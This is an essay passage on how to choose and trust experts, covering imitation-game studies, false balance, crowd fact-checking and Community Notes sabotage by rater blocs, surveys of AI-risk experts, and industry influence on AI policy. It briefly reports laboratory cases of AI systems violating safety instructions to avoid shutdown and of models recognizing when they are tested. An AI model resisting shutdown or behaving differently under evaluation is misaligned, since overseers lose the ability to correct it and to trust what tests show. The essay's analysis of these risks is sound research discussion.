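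Other researchers have found the game harder to pass. Collins's group had tested whether blind people could pass as sighted and sighted people as blind. Collins expected blind people to do better because they hear the sighted talk all their lives, and they did, by 86 per cent to 13 per cent according to *Studies of Expertise and Experience*. In *The Modified Imitation Game*, Arsal, Suss and colleagues (2021) asked eight blind and eight sighted people to describe crossing a street, once as themselves and once pretending to be in the other group, and then asked 221 judges which descriptions were genuine.

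This time the blind pretenders did not pass. Sighted judges could tell them from sighted people slightly more often than chance, a result equivalent to being right about 63 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. The judges could not ask their own questions, which should have made pretending easier. But everyone had to talk about crossing a street, where sight matters a great deal, and that subject might never have come up in Collins's version.

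Arsal and colleagues also tested 39 sighted professionals who teach blind people to get around and had thirteen years' experience on average. They were not reliably better than other sighted people at spotting a sighted person who was pretending to be blind. This casts doubt on the idea that a professional can speak for an affected group, which Collins and colleagues rely on when they recommend "virtual diversity". But the teachers only judged descriptions, and might have done better at producing them.

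Collins and Evans do not make passing the game a condition of interactional expertise, and they agree that it may set an impossibly high standard, so an organizer cannot require candidates to pass it. They suggest that people who claim to understand a field should ask themselves which kinds of question they would fail on, and whether those failures affect the claims they want to make. An organizer could ask every candidate the same thing, including the professors.

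### Whether laypeople can tell who knows

Specialists have to mark the imitation game because other people mark it badly. The two social scientists who did not know Collins's work gave every group between 17 and 20 points. One of the two physicists from other fields did no better, giving between 17 and 19. Collins concludes that the public "are very easy to fool". Two social scientists are a poor sample of the public, but one would expect this result from people who have to judge technical answers by how they sound.

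Such people may soon meet many more answers that sound right. In *Large language models eroding science understanding*, Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) took ten papers on each of two subjects from viXra, an online repository of unorthodox physics. Choosing the papers took about ten hours per subject. They uploaded the papers to customized versions of ChatGPT, with instructions to treat them as authoritative and not to give references that would lead back to viXra. Two physicists marked the answers out of ten. Ordinary ChatGPT scored between 6 and 10, while the customized versions mostly scored between 0 and 2, although their answers were fluent and detailed.

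Collins and colleagues report that the non-physicists among them could not have told the good answers from the bad without help. This is unlikely to be true of Collins on gravitational waves, if his two games were valid tests. They did not try the answers on members of the public. Still, a lobby could cheaply supply a residents' panel with expert-sounding objections, and the panel would need a specialist to recognize them as nonsense.

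Neither experiment let people use the methods citizens normally rely on, such as asking who paid for a claim or whether its author has been wrong before. Specialists also use these methods. In 1996 Joseph Weber, the physicist who had lobbied against LIGO, published a paper linking his old gravitational-wave results to bursts of gamma rays. Collins asked around and found that nobody else in the field had read it, because Weber had lost his credibility. Nineteen years later the same paper passed the main physics preprint server's automatic screening. Its text looked respectable, so only someone who knew Weber's reputation would have known to ignore it.

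### One expert on each side

Part of the denialism objection concerns people outside the panel, who may see a denier on it and conclude that experts disagree, even if he persuades none of its members. The psychologist Derek Koehler tested a very similar effect in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (2016). He told all participants how many members of a panel of economists had taken each side of various questions. The economists nearly all agreed on some questions and were divided on others. Some participants also read a comment from one economist on each side.

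Those who read the paired comments saw less agreement among the economists and distinguished less clearly between settled and open questions. They were also less likely to think the economists agreed enough on the settled questions to guide government policy. Publishing the vote beside the minority's statement is therefore not a complete remedy. This counts against giving a denier equal space in a panel's report, and suggests that President Mbeki's evenly divided AIDS panel would have misled people even if he had printed the Durban Declaration's 5,000 signatures next to its findings.

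Koehler's participants were readers, not reviewers. Members of a real panel can ask a lone dissenter why nobody agrees with him and hear his answer. An experiment with two short comments omits this exchange, which is the main reason for having a panel.

Reading an explanation beforehand can protect people from a misleading article. In *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* (2017), the psychologists John Cook, Stephan Lewandowsky and Ullrich Ecker tested this with 714 Americans, some of whom read an article that gave climate scientists and contrarians equal space. The article lowered people's estimates of how far scientists agree, especially among supporters of free markets. It did little or no harm to people who had first read either an explanation of how false balance misleads or a statement of how strongly climate scientists agree.

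A second experiment, with 392 people, used a petition against the consensus on global warming. The petition had many thousands of signatories, most of whom had no expertise in climate. Cook and colleagues warned some participants with an example from another subject, an old cigarette advertisement that cited thousands of doctors. The warning protected people against the petition without mentioning it. A council could therefore explain the general trick in advance, without predicting which lobby would try it.

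But whoever writes the warning must already know which side is misleading people. Cook and colleagues could rely on decades of climate research. The technique, like Weinel's tests, would also have worked for an official in Flint who wanted to discredit residents who were right. The experiments do not show how long the protection lasts against a campaign that continues for years.

### Small crowds and fact-checkers

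Allen, Arechar, Pennycook and Rand compared laypeople with professionals in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (2021). Three professional fact-checkers each researched all 207 news articles in the study, which Facebook's software had flagged for checking, while 1,128 Americans read only headlines and opening sentences and rated how accurate they seemed. The average rating of a small group with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans agreed with the fact-checkers about as well as the fact-checkers agreed with each other.

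The fact-checkers agreed with each other only moderately. Their ratings had a correlation of about 0.62, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and all three gave the same verdict on only about half the articles. The laypeople therefore matched a modest standard, but they did so with far less work, even though many of them were poor judges individually. Averaging works here because one person's mistakes tend to cancel another's, which is also how the independent laypeople slightly improved the vote on the smelter.

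Fresh news is harder for non-experts to judge. In *Moderating with the Mob* (2021), William Godel, Zeve Sanderson and colleagues had ordinary people and fact-checkers evaluate 135 popular stories within 72 hours of publication. No method of combining the ordinary people's answers did as well as the fact-checkers, and the crowd did best when it included only people who knew a lot about politics. Crowds may do better with older false stories because these often sound familiar or absurd, whereas nobody has had time to debunk a new one. Post-normal science is about urgent decisions on uncertain facts, so the second experiment is probably the better guide to it.

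These experiments mainly address the worry that a mixed group will judge badly, and they suggest that it often judges tolerably. They are less informative about who should belong to the group, since the researchers balanced the groups by party, and the right balance for a dispute about lead or vaccines is less obvious. They provide little evidence about denialism, because the participants were paid to rate headlines and had no reason to rate them dishonestly. Six people who agreed on their answers beforehand could have ruined the average of a small group.

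### Ratings that need agreement across camps

Community Notes, a system on the social network X, tries to deal with such blocs. Users write notes that correct or add to a post, and other users rate whether each note is helpful. A note appears publicly only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

The software does not ask anyone's politics. It looks for a pattern in past ratings and fits a simple formula to them, in which 1 means "helpful" and 0 "not helpful":

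*rating = overall average + the rater's generosity + the note's helpfulness + (the rater's position × the note's position)*

The last term accounts for the ratings that people give because a note suits their side. The remainder is the note's helpfulness, and the standard rule is to publish a note if its helpfulness reaches 0.40. Suppose that the overall average is 0.5, that the raters are equally generous, and that they fall into two camps with positions of −1 and +1. If everyone in the first camp likes a note and everyone in the second dislikes it, the formula fits the ratings perfectly with a helpfulness of zero, so the note stays hidden, even if the first camp is three times as large and 75 per cent of raters therefore like the note. If both camps like it, its helpfulness is 0.5 and it is published.

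A lobby therefore gains nothing by packing one camp with supporters of a false note, but it can do much better by blocking a true one. For example, ten people in each camp might find a note helpful. Three saboteurs then join the second camp, behave normally for a while, and rate the note unhelpful. Support in that camp falls to ten out of thirteen, or 77 per cent. The average across the camps is now 88 per cent, so the note's helpfulness is about 0.38, and it disappears. It would have won a simple vote by twenty to three. The real software has further safeguards and adjustments that this example ignores, but the weakness follows from the basic idea, because requiring both camps to agree gives each something close to a veto.

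In *Community Notes are vulnerable to rater bias and manipulation* (2025), Bao Tran Truong and colleagues found the same weakness in simulations of the full algorithm. The system suppressed many helpful notes even when no raters were trying to cheat, and 5 to 20 per cent of raters acting together could suppress the notes they targeted. The raters were artificial, so the simulations don't measure how often organized blocs have done this.

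*Algorithmic Resolution of Crowd-sourced Moderation on X in Polarized Settings across Countries* (2025), by Paul Bouchaud and Pedro Ramaciotti, compares 1.9 million notes and 135 million real ratings with data on users' politics in thirteen countries. X's software identified the main political division in each country quite accurately, but it failed to moderate the most divisive posts because the two sides seldom agreed about them. Vaccines and climate change are divisive in many countries, so the method is weakest on the subjects where a council would most want help.

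How much harm a veto does depends on what happens when the camps disagree. On X, the false post stays up without a correction, which benefits anyone who wanted it to spread. A tobacco company would have benefited from a panel that could warn smokers only with the consent of the company's own nominees. If the smelter council used such a rule, it could reverse the default and require the filters unless both camps agreed they were unnecessary. The company's bloc could then block that agreement, but would have no reason to. The residents would hold the useful veto, and the council would have to watch for a bloc on their side.

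## Surveys of AI experts: is there a group whose judgment should decide?

Giving each camp a veto makes most sense when nobody can say which camp knows more. Collins and Evans would rather find the people who know more and let them judge the technical question. In the smelter town, the council could look for people who had measured lead in soil. A government would have a harder time knowing whom to ask whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Thousands of people build AI models, far fewer study how to keep them safe, and some people with no background in AI have a record of accurate forecasts. Researchers have surveyed all three groups, and the groups' answers differ enough that a government could largely determine the advice it gets by choosing whom to ask.

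### People who build AI and people who study its dangers

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey that was emailed to 1,090 people and received 111 responses. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. Most of those emailed had published at NeurIPS, the leading machine-learning conference. To qualify, they needed only a year's experience in a machine-learning job or one accepted paper. About two thirds of respondents were academics, 16 per cent worked in industry and 9 per cent were safety researchers.

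Field asked respondents to rate statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). In the survey, "AGI", or artificial general intelligence, meant AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
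| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The answers tended to form two clusters. Some respondents saw AI as a controllable tool, thought people could switch it off, and wanted AGI fairly soon. Others saw future AI as an agent that might be uncontrollable, expected it to develop a drive to preserve itself, and favoured more caution.

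A government that consulted only the safety researchers would hear that the danger is serious, but probably only seven of them took part in Field's survey, since every average he gives for them is a whole number of sevenths. Most had been fellows of the Cambridge programme that also funded the survey. They may be right, but so few people from much the same circle cannot represent a profession.

Field suggests that many sceptics do not know the research on AI safety. Among respondents, 63 per cent had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The concept is that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some shared sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Only 21 per cent knew it well or fairly well. Field's abstract gives that 21 per cent as the share who had "heard of" the concept, which overstates respondents' ignorance. Of those who knew "scalable oversight",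 meaning methods for supervising AI more capable than its supervisors, only 15 per cent agreed that we can always turn an AI off, compared with 41 per cent of the others.

This is weak evidence that ignorance causes scepticism, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that the risks are overstated was only 0.23, which accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in answers. Field also gave each respondent one of four short texts to read: three warnings about technology and an ordinary news story about AI. None of the texts changed opinions much. They took only a few minutes to read, but the result gives little support to the idea that explaining the concepts would change sceptics' minds.

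Vocabulary is also a doubtful test of expertise. In the same survey, 43 per cent of respondents had at most heard of "empirical risk minimization", which means choosing the model with the smallest average error on its training data. Many of them presumably do this in their work without using the name. Likewise, 51 per cent expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control, though most did not know the term for this argument.

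A journalist could make the experts seem more or less worried by choosing which result to quote. Seventy-seven per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 per cent agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of them agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, because someone can think a danger is exaggerated and still want researchers to work on it.

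### A panel of risk specialists

One alternative is to ask only people who work on the risks. Saeri, Graham and colleagues did this in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) with a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. They recruited 272 experts in 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three rounds between September and November 2025.

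Saeri and colleagues defined an expert as someone with substantial knowledge of how to identify, assess or address harms from AI. Participants needed two years in a relevant job, for example at an AI laboratory, a safety organization or a think tank, or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. Saeri and colleagues found them through a database, recommendations from other participants, professional networks and a public form on which people could nominate themselves. Each participant chose which of 24 risks to rate, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. People who thought harms from AI too remote to be worth studying would seldom have met the definition of an expert, and those who qualified might not have volunteered. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their panel may be more worried than AI experts in general.

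For each risk, the participants divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. On average they gave a 21.5 per cent chance that AI with dangerous capabilities would cause catastrophic harm by late 2030 if nobody took extra precautions. The figure for weapons and cyberattacks was 21 per cent. Eighteen of the 24 risks reached at least 10 per cent.

News reports made these figures more alarming. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) gave a one-in-five chance that, within five years, AI would become dangerously capable with weapons or do harm on a scale that might kill millions of people. But in the study, a catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or a comparable harm to something like democracy or privacy, so a very expensive cyberattack that killed nobody would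 count. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the risks to estimate the chance of at least one catastrophe, because the risks overlap and one event could belong to several categories. If eighteen risks each had a 10 per cent chance, treating them as independent would give an estimate of 85 per cent.

An average can also hide disagreement. If eighty experts in a hundred put the chance at 5 per cent and the other twenty put it at 90 per cent, the average is 22 per cent, which none of them believes. Saeri and colleagues report that their experts disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophe is. The study's margin of error for dangerous capabilities, from about 17 to 26 per cent, measures how much the average might change with another set of similar experts, not how far such experts might be from the truth.

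The experts agreed more about who was most exposed to the risks and who should deal with them. For most risks, at least 90 per cent gave companies that develop general-purpose AI a responsibility rating within one point of the same high score. But the question they agreed on most, who is responsible, is partly moral and political. Machine-learning researchers have no more authority than voters on such matters, and Collins and Evans would leave the question largely to the political phase.

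Even perfect agreement on the probabilities would not have made them accurate. A Delphi study is meant to let participants learn from each other, so by the third round their answers are no longer independent. If one participant had a persuasive but mistaken argument, it could have spread to everyone, just as nine specialists could all be wrong if they trusted the same faulty dust gauge.

### People with a record of accurate forecasts

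In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that highly respected analysts of the Cold War disagreed fundamentally about how it would develop. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, recounts how this made Tetlock wonder what anyone meant by calling them experts. One answer is to ignore credentials and measure how accurate people's forecasts are. Researchers now call people "superforecasters" if they have done unusually well in forecasting tournaments, mostly on political and economic questions that had an answer within a year or two.

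The US-based Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys superforecasters, AI experts and members of the public. Its first full report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), found that the experts expected much faster progress in AI than the public did, and that the superforecasters' expectations were mostly close to the experts'. The public group is reweighted to resemble the American population, but it consists largely of people who had engaged closely with earlier studies, so it may be better informed than the general public.

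The Forecasting Research Institute ran a survey about harms from AI from 19 May to 10 June 2026. According to its report *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts and superforecasters both thought it more likely than not that AI would cause a major harmful event by 2050. The experts thought a global catastrophe was much less likely, putting its chance at 0.3 per cent by 2030, 2 per cent by 2050 and 5 per cent by 2100, according to the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

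The Delphi panel's 21.5 per cent by 2030 is about seventy times the 0.3 per cent, but different definitions could explain most of the gap. The institute defines a catastrophe as an event that kills at least a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people, while the Delphi threshold was a million deaths or a large financial loss, so someone could consistently hold both views. But Saeri and colleagues also cite research in which specialists gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters did, so the choice of panel probably matters too.

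A good track record is a better credential for forecasting than a doctorate in machine learning, though it may not carry over to new kinds of event. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions from four forecasting platforms. The collective forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. Nobody has a record of forecasting AI catastrophes, and forecasters who put the chance of one by 2050 at 2 per cent will not learn for decades whether they did well.

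Forecasts about the everyday use of AI are easier to check. In the institute's early results, reported by the online magazine Aigazine, experts expected AI to assist with 18 per cent of American working hours by 2030, up from about 4 per cent. Researchers can compare that figure with surveys of workers in 2030, and experts who make many such forecasts will build a track record. But an expert who accurately predicts how much people will use AI at work may still be a poor judge of catastrophic risks.

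Specialists' expectations about AI have changed quickly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that in large surveys of AI researchers, the median date for human-level AI moved from 2061, in results published in 2018, to 2047, in a 2023 survey. Anyone who had relied on the earlier date would have had to make new plans, though the later date could also be wrong.

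The best forecasters may soon be AI systems. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander 2026) reports that they now equal or beat the top human forecasters on ordinary questions, but nobody yet knows how well this success extends to less ordinary ones. The Forecasting Research Institute has started to ask four leading models about AI catastrophe. In September 2026 their median estimate of its probability was 0.47 per cent by 2030 and 6 per cent by 2050, three times the experts' figure for 2050. The individual models ranged from 1.5 to 7.5 per cent for 2050. OpenAI and Anthropic, which perhaps have the largest stake in the question, each made two of the models. The models also learned from much of the same text, so their four forecasts may provide little more evidence than one.

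Outsiders have already corrected this kind of research. In one early survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists to predict how the panel would later judge the pace of AI progress, but reported the answers as if they were ordinary probabilities. Readers objected, and a pseudonymous blogger explained the error in detail. The institute then revised its report, according to the comments under its *Introducing LEAP*. It didn't matter whether the blogger was on any list of experts, because the mistake was specific and anyone could check it. Arie Rip's rule that outsiders earn a hearing by making a specific claim fits this case better than a rule that admits only members of a profession.

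### The specialists differ from question to question

"AI risk" covers at least three questions, and each needs different people to answer it. The questions also belong to different kinds of science in Collins and Evans's scheme, which sorts questions by whether and when specialists are likely to agree.

| Question | Kind of science | Whose skill is relevant | What can check the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
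| What can this model do? | Normal if there is a good test, golem if specialists dispute the test | People who test models, people who build them, and specialists in the task | Running the model |
| Does this safeguard work? | Golem, and partly reflexive because attackers adapt | People who try to break safeguards, and people who work with them every day | Attempted attacks and records of use |
| How likely is a catastrophe? | Reflexive historical | Parts of many fields | Very little in advance |

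Skill at building models is most useful for finding out what a model can do, because a builder knows how to get the best performance from it. But a builder may not know whether the model's instructions for growing a virus would work, so a government needs a virologist to judge that. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) calls evaluation methods underdeveloped and warns that leading models are getting better at recognizing when they are being tested. Specialists may therefore agree on a test score and still disagree about what the model would do outside the test.

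People without technical training can help here too. The UN panel says about one in four chatbot conversations reportedly concern health or wellness. A model might do very well on a medical exam, where the question contains all the relevant facts, but badly with a frightened patient who leaves out the important symptom. Nurses know a good deal about what patients leave out, so a review of medical chatbots would be better if it included a nurse.

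Disputes about whether a safeguard works are more like the farm workers' dispute about 2,4,5-T. Suppose a company says its AI agent is safe because staff must approve every important action. This is true only if the staff read what they approve. Someone who approves 400 requests in a shift knows whether anybody reads them, and the engineer who designed the approval button may not. Under Collins and Evans's rule, that worker is an experience-based expert on the safeguard, though not on the model. People who break into computer systems for a living are also useful, because designers tend to test only for attacks they have thought of.

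Tests can often replace opinions about safeguards. In Field's survey, 35 per cent agreed that we can always turn off AIs that behave badly. The UN panel reports that in laboratory settings AI systems have violated their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Results may differ outside the laboratory, but a government would learn more from a hundred such experiments than from asking another thousand experts whether AIs can be turned off.

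The likelihood of a catastrophe is the hardest of the three questions, partly because it depends on what people do. The Delphi experts cut their estimate for dangerous capabilities from 21.5 to about 12 per cent when they assumed that governments and organizations would take pragmatic, cost-effective precautions. Estimating a single probability therefore requires predicting politics as well as technology. Despite their technical knowledge, people who build AI models may be no better than others at predicting how armies, criminals and parliaments will respond to AI, just as an engine designer may be no better than a traffic planner at guessing how many people will drive in 2050.

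A government could break the question into parts and give each to the relevant specialists. For instance, a catastrophe might require that a model can help a novice make a weapon, that someone gets past the safeguards, and that the authorities fail to respond in time. Suppose specialists put the chance of each step, given the ones before it, somewhere between 30 and 60 per cent. Multiplying the three low figures gives about 3 per cent, and the three high ones about 22 per cent. Moderate disagreement about each step can produce a large disagreement about the whole, and no specialist has expertise in all three steps. The exercise is still useful because it shows which disagreement an experiment could reduce. Laboratory tests could narrow the estimate for the first step, but almost nothing except experience would narrow the estimate for the last.

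Collins and Evans's rule therefore helps a government with the first two questions, because the government can find people who have done the relevant work. It can also find people who know parts of the answer to the third, but no core-set whose agreement would settle it. This could change, as it did for the question of what mainly causes global warming.

### A scientific conference or a wider community

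In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) argues that the conference should do for AI roughly what the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does for climate. More than 16,000 people attended NeurIPS in 2024, and no rival could match its reputation. Bommasani proposes a standing working group, a special category for consensus-building papers, and public debates with surveys before and after. As in the IPCC, the aim would be reasoned agreement rather than a majority vote, and dissenters could record their views.

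Bommasani would start with questions that suit the conference quite well, such as which tests of AI models are reliable enough for a law to require and how to decide which models a law should cover. People who build or test models know a lot about both questions. On the second, an American executive order of 2023 set a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations used in training, but researchers disagree about whether computing power is a good guide to danger. Bommasani would leave out broader questions, such as whether governments should regulate AI now.

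The plan would work much less well for questions about catastrophe. Most of the people on Field's mailing list came from NeurIPS, and most who answered knew little about AI safety research. They would need to know that research even to explain why it was mistaken. Bommasani also grants that the IPCC's search for consensus may have led it to play down extreme possibilities, and that AI experts disagree most about extreme risks. The conference might therefore reach agreement by leaving out catastrophe, the subject that worries people most.

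Conflicts of interest are another difficulty. Bommasani admits that NeurIPS depends heavily on money from AI companies and that many of its attendees come from industry, but thinks conflict-of-interest rules can manage this. Such rules may help when a reviewer has to judge a rival's paper, but they help less in deciding which models a law should cover, because a large share of the specialists work for, or hope to work for, companies that the law would affect.

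Amodio, in *A Post-Normal Science Framework for Rethinking EU AI Governance*, wants to open the process much further. The European Union's AI Act requires certain AI systems to be accurate and robust, among other things, but leaves much of the detail to technical standards, which two private organizations, CEN and CENELEC, are writing. Once the EU officially adopts a standard, a company that follows it can presume it has complied with the law. Amodio argues that such standards contain political choices. A standard on hiring software, for example, might have to set a limit on how much more often the software may wrongly reject women than men. An engineer can measure the difference but has no special right to decide how much is acceptable.

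Amodio proposes involving extended peer communities in setting these standards. She admires UNESCO's method for assessing whether countries are ready for AI, which uses committees drawn from government, business, universities and civil society. She also points out that the workers who label data and moderate content work very closely with AI systems but seldom have any authority over them. These workers are her best example because they have both a stake and relevant experience, so Funtowicz and Ravetz would admit them, as would Collins and Evans.

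However, Amodio's own evidence shows that inviting every group to take part is not enough. CEN and CENELEC already say that they involve consumer groups, trade unions and environmental groups as well as industry. According to Amodio, industry still dominates because it has far more staff, money and technical knowledge, while the other groups often cannot afford to take part on equal terms. Admitting everyone with a stake would mostly help those who can send somebody to every meeting. Amodio does not say how to choose members or what to do when one of them makes a false claim. An extended community would need at least to pay for poorer groups to take part, limit the number of seats for any one company and its partners, and publish its reasons for accepting or rejecting each objection.

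The two proposals conflict less than they seem to. NeurIPS members could judge whether a test measures wrongful rejections accurately, and a wider community could debate how many wrongful rejections to tolerate. The proposals would conflict over thresholds such as the one for computing power, because the number depends on both how well computing power predicts danger and how much danger people will accept. The conference could report how many risky models each possible threshold would miss and how many harmless ones it would catch, without recommending a threshold.

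Existing international bodies rely on selected experts rather than a conference or an open community. The International AI Safety Report of 2025, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, had 96 expert contributors, including an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD. The General Assembly appoints the 40 members of the UN's scientific panel for three years based on their expertise, with a balance of men and women and members from every region. Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel, so a government should not treat agreement between the two bodies as two wholly independent opinions.

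## Charges of denial and alarmism in the AI risk dispute

Many people who want stricter rules for AI say that the companies opposing those rules have copied the tobacco industry. Other critics of the same companies say that talk of human extinction is a smokescreen that distracts governments from harm AI already does. A review panel organizer who believed the first accusation would hesitate to include sceptics, one who believed the second would hesitate to include the people most worried about catastrophe, and one who believed both might have no candidates left.

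### Two comparisons with tobacco

In *Smokescreen*, an essay for the online magazine AI Frontiers, Hiscott (2025) objects to the demand that governments wait for firm evidence before they regulate AI. She argues that such evidence is hard to get and that companies control much of it. Researchers test AI models mainly with benchmarks, which are standardized sets of tasks, but a model that does well on them may still behave unexpectedly once the public starts using it. AI companies do a large share of the safety research themselves, and Hiscott says they have become much more secretive since 2020. She also cites a study of a few prestigious universities in which 88 per cent of AI faculty, and 97 per cent of those in ethics, had at some point worked for big technology companies or received money from them.

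These figures show how many researchers the industry could have influenced, not how many it did. The historians who exposed the tobacco companies had memos in which executives described their plan. Hiscott offers no such memo from an AI company, and her comparison rests mainly on companies' incentives. Her nearest example is a report that Meta may have entered a specially tuned model in a benchmark, so that the model it released looked better than it was. That would be exaggerating a product's quality rather than hiding a danger.

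Her strongest support comes from S. J. Green, who ran research at British American Tobacco in the 1960s and 1970s. Green later wrote that insisting on scientific proof always leads to "inaction and delay", and that it is usually the guilty party's first response. He was in a good position to know, but innocent people ask for proof too. If campaigners wanted to ban kiwi fruit because one man woke up believing it caused cancer, the importers would be right to demand evidence. It is more revealing to ask whether a company would accept any evidence at all, and whether it is withholding evidence it already has.

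*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) draws a similar lesson from tobacco. It recommends that companies be open about their internal risk assessments and that their claims be independently checked. Tobacco companies' internal assessments came out mostly through lawsuits, decades late. The recommendation is useful because it does not depend on a theory of the industry's motives. A company that has found no serious danger should lose little by publishing its tests, apart from some trade secrets.

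Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, makes nearly the opposite comparison. Writing for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, he says that tobacco executives responded to bad news by asking for more research, and that technology companies still do this when people accuse social media of being addictive. But their executives say that AI, their own product, might wipe out civilization. He thinks this claim makes present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes look small, and implies that only the makers of such powerful systems can control them.

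Kayser-Bril's evidence is mostly a sequence of events. In March 2023, while European politicians were negotiating the AI Act, Elon Musk and some other executives called for a pause on developing new language models, but none of them paused. That September, the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated a warning about extinction that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed, then praised voluntary rules that companies had drawn up in the United States. A few months later, Kayser-Bril says, she pushed to weaken the Act. He adds that official AI documents from the United States in 2016 and Europe in 2021 did not mention the collapse of society.

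ChatGPT's release in late 2022 would have alarmed some people without any strategy, although the timing is suggestive. Some of the warnings also predate the business they supposedly protect. Sam Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" in February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI. The heads of the largest technology companies mostly said the opposite. In 2023 Satya Nadella of Microsoft said he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia compared AI to a microwave oven. If fear of extinction were good for business, these men would probably have spread it.

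OpenAI, Google and Meta also opposed a California bill that would have made some safety measures compulsory. This is evidence against the popular theory that companies talk about catastrophe to get rules that only they can afford to follow. It is weaker evidence against Kayser-Bril's view that they want voluntary rules. He concedes that executives probably never agreed on this strategy in secret and more likely just noticed that the story worked. That is plausible for some of them, but it doesn't explain well why Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 to warn that AI might kill everyone by the end of the decade, since people who want to promote their company don't usually resign from it.

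The two comparisons can both be partly true, because AI companies differ and the same executive may say different things to investors and to parliament. Hiscott herself mentions the cynical reading that industry leaders overstate the danger to make themselves indispensable. But a government can't learn from either comparison how dangerous AI is. Doctors learned that smoking causes cancer by studying patients and mice, not from the tobacco memos, which explained why the public took so long to believe the doctors.

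### Counting corporate influence

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) tried to describe the industry's influence more systematically. Regulatory capture happens when officials come to serve the industry they are supposed to regulate. The researchers, most of them at Trinity College Dublin, Edinburgh, Delft and Carnegie Mellon, met weekly for ten months to discuss news reports. They listed 27 mechanisms of capture, including lobbying, the "revolving door" between government and companies, and playing down risks.

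The researchers then looked for these mechanisms in 100 news articles. They picked 25 at random from a collection their own experts had made. The other 75 were Reuters articles from the months around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the negotiations over the EU's AI Act. They drew these from 181 relevant articles, which they had selected from more than 24,000 search results. Two people read each article and recorded 249 instances in all.

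| | 25 articles from the experts' collection | 75 Reuters articles |
|---|---|---|
| Instances of capture mechanisms | 79 | 170 |
| Average per article | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| Articles that mention lobbying | 40% | 3% |
| Articles that mention the revolving door | 24% | 5% |
| Articles with no mechanism | 0 | 11 |

The articles in the first column were saved by people who study corporate influence. They save the striking ones, just as sociologists choose striking cases when they write about outsiders who defeated the experts. The second column is a better guide to ordinary news, though lobbying may be rare in it because lobbyists seldom disclose their activities to Reuters.

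The two readers also found the mechanisms hard to recognize. Before comparing notes, they had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had no mechanism in common for 35. They settled their differences by discussion and dropped any instance for which one of them still thought the evidence insufficient. This procedure is reasonable, but another pair of readers might have reached a rather different total. Birhane and colleagues say that their work is descriptive and cannot show whether any of the mechanisms changed a regulation.

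They call the situation an emergency, which their counts cannot establish, but the counts do show which arguments people used for leaving the industry alone. Forty-nine articles contained at least one such argument. The most common was that regulation stifles innovation, in 16 articles, followed by complaints about red tape, in 15. Others appealed to national interest or competitiveness. Someone can make all these arguments while accepting every scientific finding about AI. Tobacco companies disputed that smoking causes cancer, whereas a minister who says that the AI Act will eliminate jobs in Europe is disputing an economic forecast and expressing a view about what matters. He may be wrong, and he may have been lobbied, but he is not denying a danger.

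The list of mechanisms also covers both comparisons with tobacco. A company that hides its product's harms is "undermining risks", and one that boasts of its product's powers without evidence is "hyping technologies". The total of 249 is therefore not evidence for either Hiscott or Kayser-Bril over the other.

### Paid opinion

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI developers and a few rich individuals gave more than $180 million to political groups tied to the industry before the November 2026 American elections. The donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Brockman has supported Leading the Future, a group that spends heavily against candidates who favour regulating AI. OpenAI says that he did so in a personal capacity and that the company has given the group nothing.

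Money for elections is a problem for democracy, but it is not denial, since these donors say openly that they want friendlier politicians. Secretly paying people to express opinions is closer to what the tobacco companies did. Leading the Future has a sister organization, Build American AI, which does not have to disclose its donors. In 2026 a marketing agency working for Build American AI offered influencers deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video about the threat from Chinese AI. The agency also approached Taylor Lorenz, a journalist who specializes in paid influencers, and she published the details.

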